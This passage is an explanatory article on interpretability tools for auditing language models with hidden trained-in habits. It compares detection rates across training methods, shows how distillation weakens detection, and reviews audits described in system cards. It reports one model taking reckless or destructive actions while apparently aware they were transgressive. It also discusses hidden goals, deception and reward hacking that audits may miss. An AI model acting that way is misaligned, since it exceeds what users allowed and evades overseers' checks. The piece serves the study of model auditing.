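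They applied four techniques to the organisms. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The others were steering with activation differences and two ways of translating activations into tokens, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. A technique usually worked much better on some versions of a habit than on others. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the habit, the technique and the base model. The hardest organisms to interpret were often those trained with the habit mixed into the base model's original post-training data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

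Szablewski and colleagues also trained some submarine organisms on synthetic examples and others on examples adapted from existing data, keeping the methods and the strength of the habit the same. The organisms trained on synthetic examples were generally harder to interpret. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect. This pattern fits the distribution view quite well, because the tools' findings depended more on the data than on chance events during training. But the researchers tested data order only for the baking habit, which most of the tools could barely detect, so the scores had little room to vary, and the repeated runs all started from the same base model.

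Distillation produced the largest drop. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models, from a different base model, to imitate the organisms' responses. The imitators displayed the habit about as often as the original organisms, but the activation oracle identified it 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in the originals. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning text may have been stylistically unnatural. The imitators never saw that text, so a tool that had detected its odd style rather than the habit would have less to find in them.

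The tool's detection rate affects how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden habit, and the tool gives a false alarm for 2% of models without one. A negative result lowers that probability to about 6% if the tool detects 41.1% of habits, but only to about 9% if it detects 16.3%. The auditor usually won't know which detection rate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows which training method best resembles how a real hidden goal would arise.

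Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in many different ways, including by distillation, and matching how strongly they display the behaviour. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues suggest, does not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four.

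### Audits of released models

Anthropic has used several of these tools to assess its own Claude models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another and the output. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts during post-training, flagged those with unusually high activations for features such as deception and reward hacking, then grouped them and filtered for concerning behaviour. This is a sensible use of an imperfect signal, because a deception feature that responds to a story about a liar only wastes the time it takes to examine the transcript.

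Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. The evidence for the actions does not depend on the activations, but the claim about awareness is harder to assess, because a network could represent an action as wrong simply by processing a description of it, as GLM seems to have done with Gemini's transcripts. A useful control would be to run the same transcripts through a model that doesn't take such actions. If its activations looked the same, the activations would be more informative about the transcript than about the state of the model that acted.

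Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. Its case against pervasive misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. That experience is relevant if the models had similar training, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts. One limitation the report lists is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

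The same report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from Anthropic's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, both repeat the new rating. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it was based on the models' behavior rather than on findings about their internals.
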